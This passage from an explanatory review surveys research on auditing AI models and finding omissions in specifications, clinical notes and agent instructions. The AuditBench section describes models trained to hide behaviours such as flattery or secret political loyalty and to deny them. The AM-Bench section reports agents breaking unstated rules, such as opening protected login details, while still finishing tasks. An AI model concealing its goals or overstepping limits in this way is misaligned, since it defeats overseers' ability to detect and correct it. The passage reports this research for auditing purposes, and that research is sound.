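Newer tools apply similar search strategies to language models, and use language models to write the tests. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a limited number of questions between new topics and variations on questions that the model got wrong. It chooses where to look next using a score much like the bandit's, which adds a bonus for rarely tried questions to the past failure rate. It uses only questions whose answers it can verify.

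In November, *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. A language model proposes a cause for each failure. ProbeAgent then builds new tasks that contain the proposed cause in a different setting, and checks whether the agent makes the same mistake. Across 22 combinations of model and supporting software, it collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions of failure types, such as planning a step without carrying it out. Two people who checked a sample accepted 90% of the descriptions and rejected 83% of similar ones that didn't apply.

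The proposed causes did less well. ProbeAgent began testing 119 of them on new tasks and completed the full set of at least three tasks for 94. Of those 94, only 20 (21%) led to the same mistake in at least two-thirds of the tasks, and 48 (51%) didn't lead to it in any. An accurate description of one failure evidently doesn't reliably predict whether the agent will fail that way again.

ProbeAgent also found omissions in its own tests. The language models that built the tasks went through 1,451 rounds of drafting, and a separate AI reviewer examined the drafts that passed the automatic checks. In 255 rounds, the reviewer reported that the program grading the task enforced a requirement that the instructions didn't state. In 220, it reported that the instructions left out a rule needed to solve the task. The reviewer could compare the instructions directly with the grading program, but most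 specifications have no similar reference to check against.

Researchers can measure what share of problems an auditor finds if they plant the problems themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58%.

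Another tool, which gave the investigator results from Petri, lowered the success rate to 30.9%. Petri is an automated auditor that expands short instructions into long conversations with a model. With its results, the investigator recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but got worse at spotting other behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to Petri's standard instructions, which mainly cover opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026) reports that giving Petri a codebase sometimes reduced the amount of bad behaviour it elicited, and that giving it transcripts of the model's past behaviour brought no convincing benefit.

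Every automated auditor also needs some standard for what counts as a failure. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tests customer-service agents at the limits of their written policy and rejects any test whose criteria conflict with that policy. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) prompts an agent for 50 inputs that would expose faulty programs, and checks those programs against a trusted reference program. The auditors in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) sort failures into eight fixed categories. A tool that takes a shop's policy as correct cannot detect that the policy lacks a refund rule its customers would expect.

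### How this differs from eliciting requirements

| Method | What is searched | Who can recognize a find | Cost of checking one | What lies outside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games such as Beat the Machine | The open web | A trusted judge | Reading one page | Errors that players don't think of |
| Bandit and coverage algorithms | A fixed set of confident answers | Anyone who knows the right label | One label | Inputs outside the set |
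| Exploratory machine learning | A list of possible measurements | A specialist with the new data | A new measurement, such as a CT scan, for a sample of cases | Measurements missing from the list |
| Slice discovery | Errors in labelled data | A person who describes the group and tests the description | Labelling enough new examples to measure accuracy | Kinds of input missing from the data |
| Language-model auditors | Tests that a model can write | A grading program, a reference answer or another model | Mostly computing time | Anything the standard doesn't count as a failure |
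| Requirements elicitation | What people, documents and records can reveal | Someone who will use the system or answer for it | That person's time and judgement, and sometimes a prototype | Needs and dangers that no source covers |

Looking for omitted requirements differs from this research mainly in the oracle, the source of correct labels. A white dog is a dog whether or not anyone has checked the photo, and most people who look at it will agree, so the oracle's answer settles the question. An omitted requirement has no label until a person recognizes it as something they want. If an AI reviewer points out that the specification for an online shop doesn't mention refunds, the owner has to decide whether that matters. The owner might say that another system handles refunds, or might say no only because they haven't pictured the situation yet, and change their mind after the first complaint.

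Labelling instructions are an intermediate case. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) starts from questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" Online workers search the internet for images that the instructions leave unclear, perhaps a wolf or a toy dog. These images have no right answer until the requester, the person who wants the labels, decides whether they should count. The images and the requester's decisions then become part of the instructions. In tests on six tasks, this made other workers' labels more accurate, and well-chosen unclear examples helped more than random ones. The idea came partly from Beat the Machine, but here a customer judges the finds by making a choice. A concrete image makes that choice easy, and an example of the system in use could do the same for a customer reading a specification.

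Spreading effort across groups should also work for specifications. A reviewer with time for 30 questions could divide them among topics or kinds of user, ask about each at least once, and return to those where gaps turn up. This would counter the narrow thinking that Bond and colleagues found in their students. The approach helps most if omissions cluster, which is plausible when a writer has misunderstood one subject. But the groups have to come from outside the document, because its own sections leave out any topic the writer forgot.

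Rewarding novelty should work for AI reviewers of specifications too. A fifth flag about payment errors is less useful than a first flag about blind customers, so anyone scoring an AI reviewer could count distinct kinds of omission instead of flags. When early versions of Beat the Machine paid people the same for every error, they supplied the easiest ones.

Confidence scores don't transfer to specifications, because missing sentences have no scores. Sampling from a fixed set doesn't transfer either, because an omission isn't in any set until somebody suggests it. An AI reviewer could create such a set by listing many possible omissions. A bandit algorithm could then choose which ones to ask the customer about first, using the customer's answers as labels. The search could still find only omissions on that list.

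## Can language models tell what is missing from a document?

Language models are much better at detecting false statements in a document than missing ones. They do better if they first list what the document should contain and then look for each item, but in a 2026 test on doctors' notes, the best such method failed to find nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Tools for finding missing software requirements have found up to 81% of them, but only in tests where researchers had deleted the requirements on purpose. Such deletions are probably easier to find than real omissions.

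### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify missing text in about the easiest setting possible. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and records of changes to computer code. Then they gave 14 models both the complete and the shortened versions and asked which lines were missing.

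They scored the answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. On recall alone, a model could have scored 100% by copying out the whole original.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. It scored 95% on the numbers and 87% on the poems but only 31% on the code, where no model scored above 40%. A short conventional program could do the whole task perfectly.

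The models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. With deleted lines, the same models had scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code. The choice of inserted text may explain part of the difference, since lines from Harry Potter stand out in a computer program.

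The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suspect that when many lines are missing, some gaps run together, so a model can recite the original until it reaches a line that survived, whereas scattered single gaps interrupt it more often. The F1 score may also contribute, because the same few false alarms lower precision more when there are fewer real gaps to find. Either way, the nearly complete documents that careful writers give reviewers are the harder case.

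The researchers attribute the overall weakness to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to work out which parts of a text are relevant to each other. Attention works by matching "keys" that belong to each piece of text, and a deleted line has no key to match. To test this explanation, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Average scores rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed where the gaps were and how many there were, which would help a person too.

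All 14 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. An assistant that can run code could compare the two files with a program. But Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find omissions in ordinary use, where nobody supplies the complete version and the missing thing may be an idea rather than a line.

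### AI judges and clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors people found in these notes. Companies often check the notes with an AI judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. The transcript is an external reference, but its wording differs from the note's, so no simple program can compare them.

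In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues tested whether these judges notice omissions (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). They needed notes with exactly one known gap, but they couldn't assume clinicians' notes were otherwise complete, because all 98 that they checked differed from the transcript in at least one important way. So they used language models to list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to include those facts, and then removed one fact at a time. The test set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 complete ones.

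The first measure was how often a judge scored a flawed note lower than the complete version of the same note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered statements but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

In practice, a judge has no complete version of a note to compare it with. The researchers therefore also measured how many notes with omissions each judge flagged, and how many complete notes it flagged by mistake. They considered a judge usable only if it flagged at most 10% of the complete notes. Within that limit, the best of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

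Several obvious remedies changed how often the judges raised an alarm without making them much better at telling the two kinds of note apart.

| Change to the judge | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy (range over four versions) | From 1–10% to 5–42% | From 2–9% to 6–32% |
| Ask for a score out of ten instead of yes or no (range over four versions) | From 10–42% to 1–8% | From 7–32% to 2–7% |
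| Ask eight times and combine the scores (best version) | From 5% to 8% | From 6% to 7% |
| Add an instruction to report omissions | From 13% to 26% | 12% both times |

Only the explicit instruction to report omissions helped without causing more false alarms, and the judge it helped was already raising too many. The researchers also tried an optimizer, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but its gains disappeared on notes it hadn't seen.

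Longer reasoning helped more. On a subset of the notes, a plain judge scored incomplete notes below their complete versions 67% of the time with longer reasoning, up from 57%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference with a carefully written prompt that included eight worked examples. The judges also got better at spotting added or altered statements, so the gap between that ability and spotting omissions widened.

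These results come from one GPT model. Given the same plain request for completeness, a Gemini model did better, flagging 19% to 21% of the notes with omissions and only 1% to 4% of the complete ones. An AI judge can therefore sometimes find an omission when asked to look for one. The researchers couldn't turn off the Gemini model's reasoning, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from the model or the extra reasoning. The Gemini judges were still worse at detecting omissions than other errors, scoring at most 68% on pairs with omissions and 95% or more on pairs with added or altered statements.

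People may not have the same imbalance. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of other planted errors. The task was different, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Listing the facts first

The researchers think the question "Is anything missing?" fails because it gives a judge nothing to look for. "Does the note record the patient's allergy?" is a question about something specific, and a judge can answer it by searching the note. They built a procedure that turns the open question into many specific ones:

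1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and looks again for any that seem to be absent.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

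Suppose a patient has pain under her right ribs and mentions that she is allergic to the antibiotic clindamycin. When the doctor presses on the sore spot, she catches her breath in pain. This is a positive Murphy's sign, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The doctor's note describes the pain under "History" and a soft abdomen under "Examination". It lists probable gallbladder inflammation "in view of positive Murphy's sign" under "Assessment".

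| Fact from the transcript | Grade | In the note? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain under the right ribs | Critical | Yes, under "History" | No flag |
| Allergic to clindamycin | Critical | No | Flag |
| Positive Murphy's sign | Critical | Yes, under "Assessment" | No flag |
| Pain began after a meal | Supporting | No | No flag, because the fact isn't critical |

The doctor gets a warning that the allergy is missing from the note, with the transcript passage that mentions it. The check works less well for Murphy's sign, which belongs under "Examination", where another doctor would look for it. The check found the sign elsewhere in the note and gave no warning.

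This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues also got results from one of the optimizer's prompts, which told the judge to list the facts and check each one. It had failed at first because the researchers had allowed the model almost no room to reason. With more room, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the four-step procedure. However, it returned only a score, so somebody would have to reread the note to find out what was missing.

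Both methods did better when the missing fact was critical. The four-step procedure caught 40% of those omissions and the single prompt caught 59%.

Most of the benefit came from answering separately for each fact. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. Averaging the separate answers also made omissions hard to detect, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. A similar method that checked about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation flagged nearly every complete note, so the list also has to be selective.

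The four-step procedure is worse at catching invented facts because it looks for missing ones, and an invented statement leaves all the real facts in place. Anyone who uses it needs a second judge to check whether the note's contents are accurate.

Both methods almost always missed facts that, like Murphy's sign in the example, were gone from their main place in the note but restated elsewhere. The four-step procedure flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions matter even though the fact is still in the note, because the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor who consulted only the relevant section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately.

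Restatements account for fewer than a third of the misses, though. The single prompt missed 185 notes. In 70 of them the fact was completely gone, and in another 62 only a fragment of it remained.

The thresholds also failed on real notes. The researchers applied both methods to 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission that a panel of models had verified. The four-step procedure flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the rest, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably correct, because real notes leave out more than the panel had verified. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold using the real notes, it flagged 32% of the notes with verified omissions and 5% of the rest.

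Another weakness is that nobody outside the research team has judged the omissions in the test set. The four-step procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed about ten notes. A physician who was one of the study's authors reviewed these without knowing which method had given which answer, and agreed with the procedure every time.

The same approach should work for any specification that has a more complete source to list items from. For Mars Polar Lander's software specification, that source was the system requirements.

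### Searching for missing requirements

The specification is often the first place anyone has written the requirements down, so no fuller source exists to compare it with. A tool then has to suggest what might be missing based on something else, such as its training, other projects or interviews.

In *Improving Requirements Completeness*, Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2023) made an early attempt using BERT, a small language model from 2018 trained to fill in blanks. They hid half of each specification, blanked out words in the visible half and had BERT suggest 15 words for each blank. They counted a suggestion as relevant if it closely matched a term that appeared only in the hidden half. In their example, one visible requirement called for a warning when a connectivity issue cut off three or more users. With "connectivity" blanked out, BERT suggested "network" and "traffic", among other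 words, and one of the hidden requirements was about monitoring network traffic.

On 20 specifications that weren't used to develop the method, BERT's suggestions covered 40% of the missing terms, and 12% of the suggestions were relevant. When only a tenth of each document was hidden, coverage hardly changed, but just 2.25% of the suggestions were relevant, or about one in 44. BERT made more suggestions because it had more text to work from, and there were fewer missing terms to find. For any reviewer, precision falls as a specification gets closer to complete, unless false alarms decrease as fast as omissions do. A suggested word like "traffic" is also only a hint, and someone still has to work out which requirement is missing.

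Early chatbots were disappointing as reviewers. In *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Compete with Human Requirements Reviewers?*, Seifert, Jöckel and colleagues (2025) repeated an inspection experiment with GPT-4-Turbo in place of computer science students. They tried prompts with a checklist, with a description of a particular reader's perspective, and with no special guidance. With every prompt, the model reported few defects, and its reports rarely matched the sample solution, though a report that isn't in the sample solution may still describe a real defect. The experiment covered defects in general, so it doesn't isolate omissions, and GPT-4-Turbo is far behind current models.

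Combining models gave better results. In *Detecting and Repairing Incomplete Software Requirements with Multi-LLM Ensembles*, Kassab and AbdElhameed used DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, all available in 2025. The models first draw up a domain model from the specification, then look for anything in it, or any function usual in the field, that no requirement covers. To test the tool, the researchers deleted high- and medium-priority requirements from specifications for a methane monitor, a smart home, a patient monitor and an Antarctic research station.

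On average, Claude recovered 52.5% of the deleted requirements, GPT-4o mini 46.3% and DeepSeek 18.6%. Recall varied widely between documents. Claude and GPT-4o mini recovered every deleted requirement in the first specification, but no model recovered more than 20% in the third. Combining the models helped because they noticed different omissions. When GPT-4o mini merged the suggestions of all three, average recall rose to 80.6%. Majority voting, which suits questions with one right answer, reached only 61.3% because it discards any omission that only one model noticed.

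The models also made suggestions that matched none of the deleted requirements. Kassab and AbdElhameed judged these themselves and found more than 95% plausible. They use this figure as a substitute for precision, but their standard was lenient. A suggestion could count as plausible if it used the specification's concepts, covered an unhandled situation and was common in the field, even if a customer would not want it.

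### Comparing a project with its peers

Other specifications can also serve as a reference. *Detecting Underspecification in Software Requirements via k-NN Coverage Geometry* (Yang, Janovec and Bavautdin, 2026) describes GeoGap, a program that looks for types of requirement, such as security or usability, that other projects have and the project under review lacks. It converts each requirement into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that requirements with similar meanings get similar numbers. For every requirement in the other projects, it finds the closest one in the specification under review. If the distance between them is unusually large compared with the distances for other projects, there may be a gap. GeoGap also estimates how many requirements of each type the project has, then ranks the types by how likely they are to be missing.

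The researchers tested GeoGap on 621 requirements from 15 projects. They removed one to three types of requirement from each project in turn and calculated the probability that GeoGap ranked a removed type as more likely to be missing than an intact one. For the six projects with at least 50 requirements, that probability was 0.935. Simply counting the requirements of each type did about as well (0.933), but people had to label every requirement first.

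GeoGap was much worse at finding partial gaps. When a quarter of a type's requirements remained, its score fell to 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected from ranking the types at random. But random ranking scored only 0.345 in the main test, so small differences between these figures mean little. GeoGap also couldn't identify which topics were missing within a type. It might detect that a hospital system had no security requirements, but it probably wouldn't detect a missing encryption rule if the system did require passwords. It can't flag a concern that all the other projects have overlooked too.

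### Assumptions and unstated needs

Two studies from 2026 look for things that people leave unsaid. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, October 2026) tries to find the assumptions behind individual requirements. The system picks out words that seem vague, such as "quickly" in "Doctors can update patient records quickly". A language model then suggests what the writer may have assumed, perhaps that an update takes less than half a second, and drafts a question for the analyst. If the analyst confirms an answer, the system rewrites the requirement.

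The method reached 81% precision and 78% recall on a collection of 312 requirements with 847 annotated assumptions. A language model given only a plain request reached 63% precision and 61% recall.

The paper is inconsistent about who wrote the annotations behind these figures. Its introduction says the annotation was manual, but the dataset section describes a program that sent each requirement to a language model and saved the assumptions it returned. If the second description is right, the test mainly measures how well one language model agrees with another. The test also scored each assumption by how much its wording overlapped with an annotation, so a correct assumption in different words could be marked wrong.

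The system starts from vague words, which limits what it can find. Asking what "quickly" means is useful, but any reader who stops at the word can see that gap. The Mars Polar Lander clauses that rested on a false assumption about its sensors were precise, so they contained no vague word for the system to start from.

Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, worked with the cybersecurity company eSentire. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of 12 interviews, each about an hour long, in which staff described their work. The model first extracted explicit requests for automation. It found all of them, and 73% of what it extracted was correct. But there were only about 16 real requests, and these figures come from the best of four settings that the researchers tried on the same transcripts. Most of the false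 alarms were descriptions of manual work that the speaker hadn't asked to change.

The researchers then gave the model a description of the company's software and asked for latent requirements, which are useful things the software could do but nobody had requested. One interview covered checking recorded calls, which took two hours a month for each analyst. The model proposed transcribing the calls and screening them automatically.

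Two experts from the company, who hadn't helped write the paper, rated 104 such proposals. On average they thought 75% would save time, though they agreed with each other only moderately. Their most common complaint was that the proposals lacked technical detail. Some proposals were beyond what the company's tools could do.

The experts know the work, so their opinion is better evidence of value than a match with a deleted sentence. But a good idea for saving time isn't necessarily an omission. If someone had reminded the staff of it, they might have called it important or merely nice to have. The study also has no recall figure for latent requirements.

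| Study | Where the suggestions come from | Recall | Precision | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luitel and colleagues | BERT's training | About 40% of missing terms | 12% with half the text hidden, 2% with a tenth hidden | Automatic match with the hidden text |
| Kassab and AbdElhameed | Three language models | 19–53% for one model, 81% for the best combination | Not measured; over 95% of extra suggestions plausible | The two authors |
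| Yang and colleagues | 14 other projects | Not measured; ranking score of 0.935 for whole types in larger projects | Not measured | Automatic comparison with the removed types |
| Singh and colleagues | A language model, starting from vague words | 78% | 81% | Automatic word overlap with annotations, possibly by a language model |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, stated requests | Interview transcripts | 100% | 73% | One author, using a list that company experts had checked |
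| Sivakumar and colleagues, latent requirements | Transcripts and a description of the company's software | Not measured | 75% rated as saving time | Two company experts |

### What a deletion test can show

A requirement deleted from a document is one that somebody had already thought of. Recovering it shows that a model can supply something a competent writer would include, which is useful when the real writer is less competent or in a hurry. Recovering deleted requirements is weaker evidence that the model can find what a whole team has overlooked.

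Requirements that were deleted from a document are probably easier to find than ones the writer never thought of, partly because deletion leaves traces. Whoever wrote the rest of the document had the deleted requirement in mind and may have alluded to it in a definition or a neighbouring clause. A writer who never thought of refunds is less likely to have left any hint of them. Fox and colleagues failed in 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Luitel's method depends on such traces.

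The second reason is that the requirements people remember to write tend to be the usual ones for their field, and language models are trained on text about those. Claude and GPT-4o mini easily recovered the rules about alarms and ventilation that had been deleted from the methane monitor's specification. If a specification is public, the complete version may even have been in a model's training data.

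Deletion tests can also penalize a model for a correct finding. If the model points out a real omission that the original writer missed, an automatic comparison counts it as a false alarm. A deletion test may overstate how many real omissions a model would find and understate the value of its other suggestions.

Deleting facts from clinical notes resembles how facts go missing from them in practice. A patient or doctor says something aloud and the scribe leaves it out, so the missing fact is one that somebody has already expressed. The same was true of the sentence missing from the lander's software specification, but not of the sensors' false signal.

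Tests built by annotation have a similar limit. A person or a model writes down what each requirement leaves unsaid, and a tool gets credit only for finding what the annotator thought of. An annotator who knows the field well makes the test better, but can't list a danger that nobody in the field knows about.

A more realistic test would use omissions that engineers discovered later. Researchers could give a model a spacecraft's pre-launch specification and see whether it flags the absence of requirements that engineers added after anomalies like those that Lutz and Mikulski studied. This would still cover only omissions that eventually caused trouble. The records would also have to be unpublished, because a model reviewing Mars Polar Lander's specification today might rely on accounts in its training data of how the mission ended.

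## Do AI assistants ask about what an instruction leaves out?

AI assistants often start work on incomplete instructions without asking about the gaps. In a test from May 2026, one model asked its user a question in 52% of sessions, another in 23%, and a third never asked. Agents that don't know the goal tend to get stuck, so asking can help them a lot, but an agent can finish a task without learning of a limit the user didn't state. Researchers have trained models to ask fewer and more useful questions, mostly with simulated users, who answer more readily than people do.

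### Three ways to deal with a gap

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send the team last quarter's sales figures. The company's financial year starts in February, so "last quarter" could mean the last calendar quarter or the last financial quarter. The assistant can pick one and say nothing, ask which one the manager means, or pick one and state that assumption in the message.

An assistant that guesses silently does no harm if it guesses right, but if it guesses wrong, the manager may not find out until somebody has acted on the figures. Asking a question prevents the mistake but interrupts the manager, who may have delegated the task to avoid thinking about it. Stating the assumption avoids the interruption, but it helps only if the manager reads it while the mistake is still easy to undo.

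An assistant has to notice a gap in an instruction before it can ask about it or state an assumption. A single confidence score is a poor guide to whether there is a gap. A shopping assistant may have low confidence because it has found many similar shirts, or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size, and only the second problem calls for a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore prompts a model to report its doubt about the next action separately from its doubt about the request. The agent asks a question when its doubt about the request passes a threshold. In a simulated household where half the tasks lacked a detail, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by an average of 73% across five models, compared with a prompt that used one confidence score.

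### What happens when the model guesses

In a November 2026 experiment, Onagh and Nayebi had 72 people write a short program with help from ChatGPT-4o (*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). All of them had taken a course in requirements engineering. One of the two tasks was to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours". The description didn't specify those hours or whether a meeting could start the minute another ended.

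A third of the participants could start prompting straight away. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer one, which also covered invariants (things that must always be true), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program and grouped the tests by the kind of mistake each was designed to catch.

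| | No template | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed, out of 33 (average) | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failure rate: broken invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failure rate: omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Failure rate: unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Failure rate: edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Failure rate: tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody told the third group the missing rules, but the long template led people to think of some, which left fewer for the model to guess. Headings had not helped Bond and colleagues' business students omit less, perhaps because a heading like "professional benefits" is a vaguer reminder than "behaviours the system must not exhibit".

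Only one of the 72 programs passed every test, partly because the tests included rules that the researchers considered plausible but the description never mentioned. In a simple comparison, the groups' failures differed by far more than expected by chance. In an adjusted model, however, the long template's advantage over no template was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

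People who had written no specification overestimated the share of tests their program would pass by about 23 percentage points. Those with the long template had better programs but underestimated the share by 22 points, presumably because listing what could go wrong gave them more reasons to doubt the code.

Guesses can do more damage when the model acts on its own. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed every rule in the complete version, including any the researchers had removed.

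| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents given no goal usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. Agents given no constraints finished as often as those given complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. A user who looked only at the result could easily have mistaken it for a success.

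The 0% partly reflects how the researchers built the tasks. They gave the agents restricted tools, including some that opened protected information, so an agent that didn't know the rule could easily break it. Whether it should have guessed the rule depends on what the rule was. A careful employee would hesitate before opening somebody's login details even if nobody had told them not to, but might not guess that a particular data source was off limits.

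The agents rarely asked. When instructions were unclear, they requested information or permission in about a tenth of runs with three of the harnesses and in 27% with the fourth. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect whether it asks.

Nobody answered these requests, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have improved the success rate. For each run that contained a request, they substituted the average result on the same task with complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints are missing. Both estimates are generous because a user's reply might not supply everything the instructions left out.

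### How often models ask, and when an answer still helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, each in 100 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked the user in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task, and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

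The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh, since the instructions in every session had a gap, though some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude, and its questions tended to be more specific, but it succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the questions helped.

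A second experiment directly measured how much an answer helps. The researchers turned off the tool for asking questions and inserted the missing information themselves, as a message from the user, at a chosen point in the work. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
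|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the short tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as useful as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that has chosen the wrong approach may have few actions left to change it. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, was less useful at the start and lost its value more gradually.

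In code repair, an answer given 90% of the way through was still better than no answer for every kind of missing information, so the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none is too broad. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, which may be why some of the figures go up and down.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask about goals too late, but they observed these questions during office work, where the timing of an answer about the goal made no reliable difference and agents mostly failed even with full instructions. In the short tool-use tasks, the questions would have come too late.

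### Interviewing a simulated customer

A model that has to ask questions may still miss most of what the user wants. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), models interviewed a simulated customer about 101 planned websites. The customer opened with a short request, such as one for a site where people can search for stocks and generate reports. The requests left out a total of 632 requirements about interaction (what users can do), content (what the site displays) and visual style. The model could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and decided when to stop. Another language model judged which requirements the questions had uncovered.

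| Model | Turns (average) | Recovered overall | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

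Most of the models stopped early, as human analysts do. But GPT-5.2 used almost all its turns and still recovered only 13%, so persistence alone wasn't enough. Letting the models reason before each question made their early questions more useful but didn't reliably improve recovery. When DeepSeek reasoned first, it asked half as many questions and its recovery fell to 19%.

Jin and colleagues regard the near-zero rate for style as a structural weakness, but an instruction to ask about appearance might be enough to fix it. A real customer may still be unable to answer the question before seeing a design. Similarly, the developers studied by Shankar and colleagues settled some of their criteria only while grading.

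The test can also fail to credit good questions. The researchers told the simulated customer to say it didn't care about anything outside the list of hidden requirements. If a model asked whether blind people could use the site, and the researchers hadn't listed this, the customer would say it didn't matter. The study also has no score for human interviewers, so we don't know how much better a person would have done.

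### Choosing a question by expected information gain

An assistant that can ask only one or two questions needs a way to choose them. One rule is to ask the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, start from the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

gain(Q) = H(G) − Σ P(a | Q) · H(G | Q, a)

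G is the user's goal, Q is a possible question, and a is a possible answer to it. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible goal. Entropy is 0 bits when one goal is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The first term is the uncertainty before asking, and the sum is the average uncertainty after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability.

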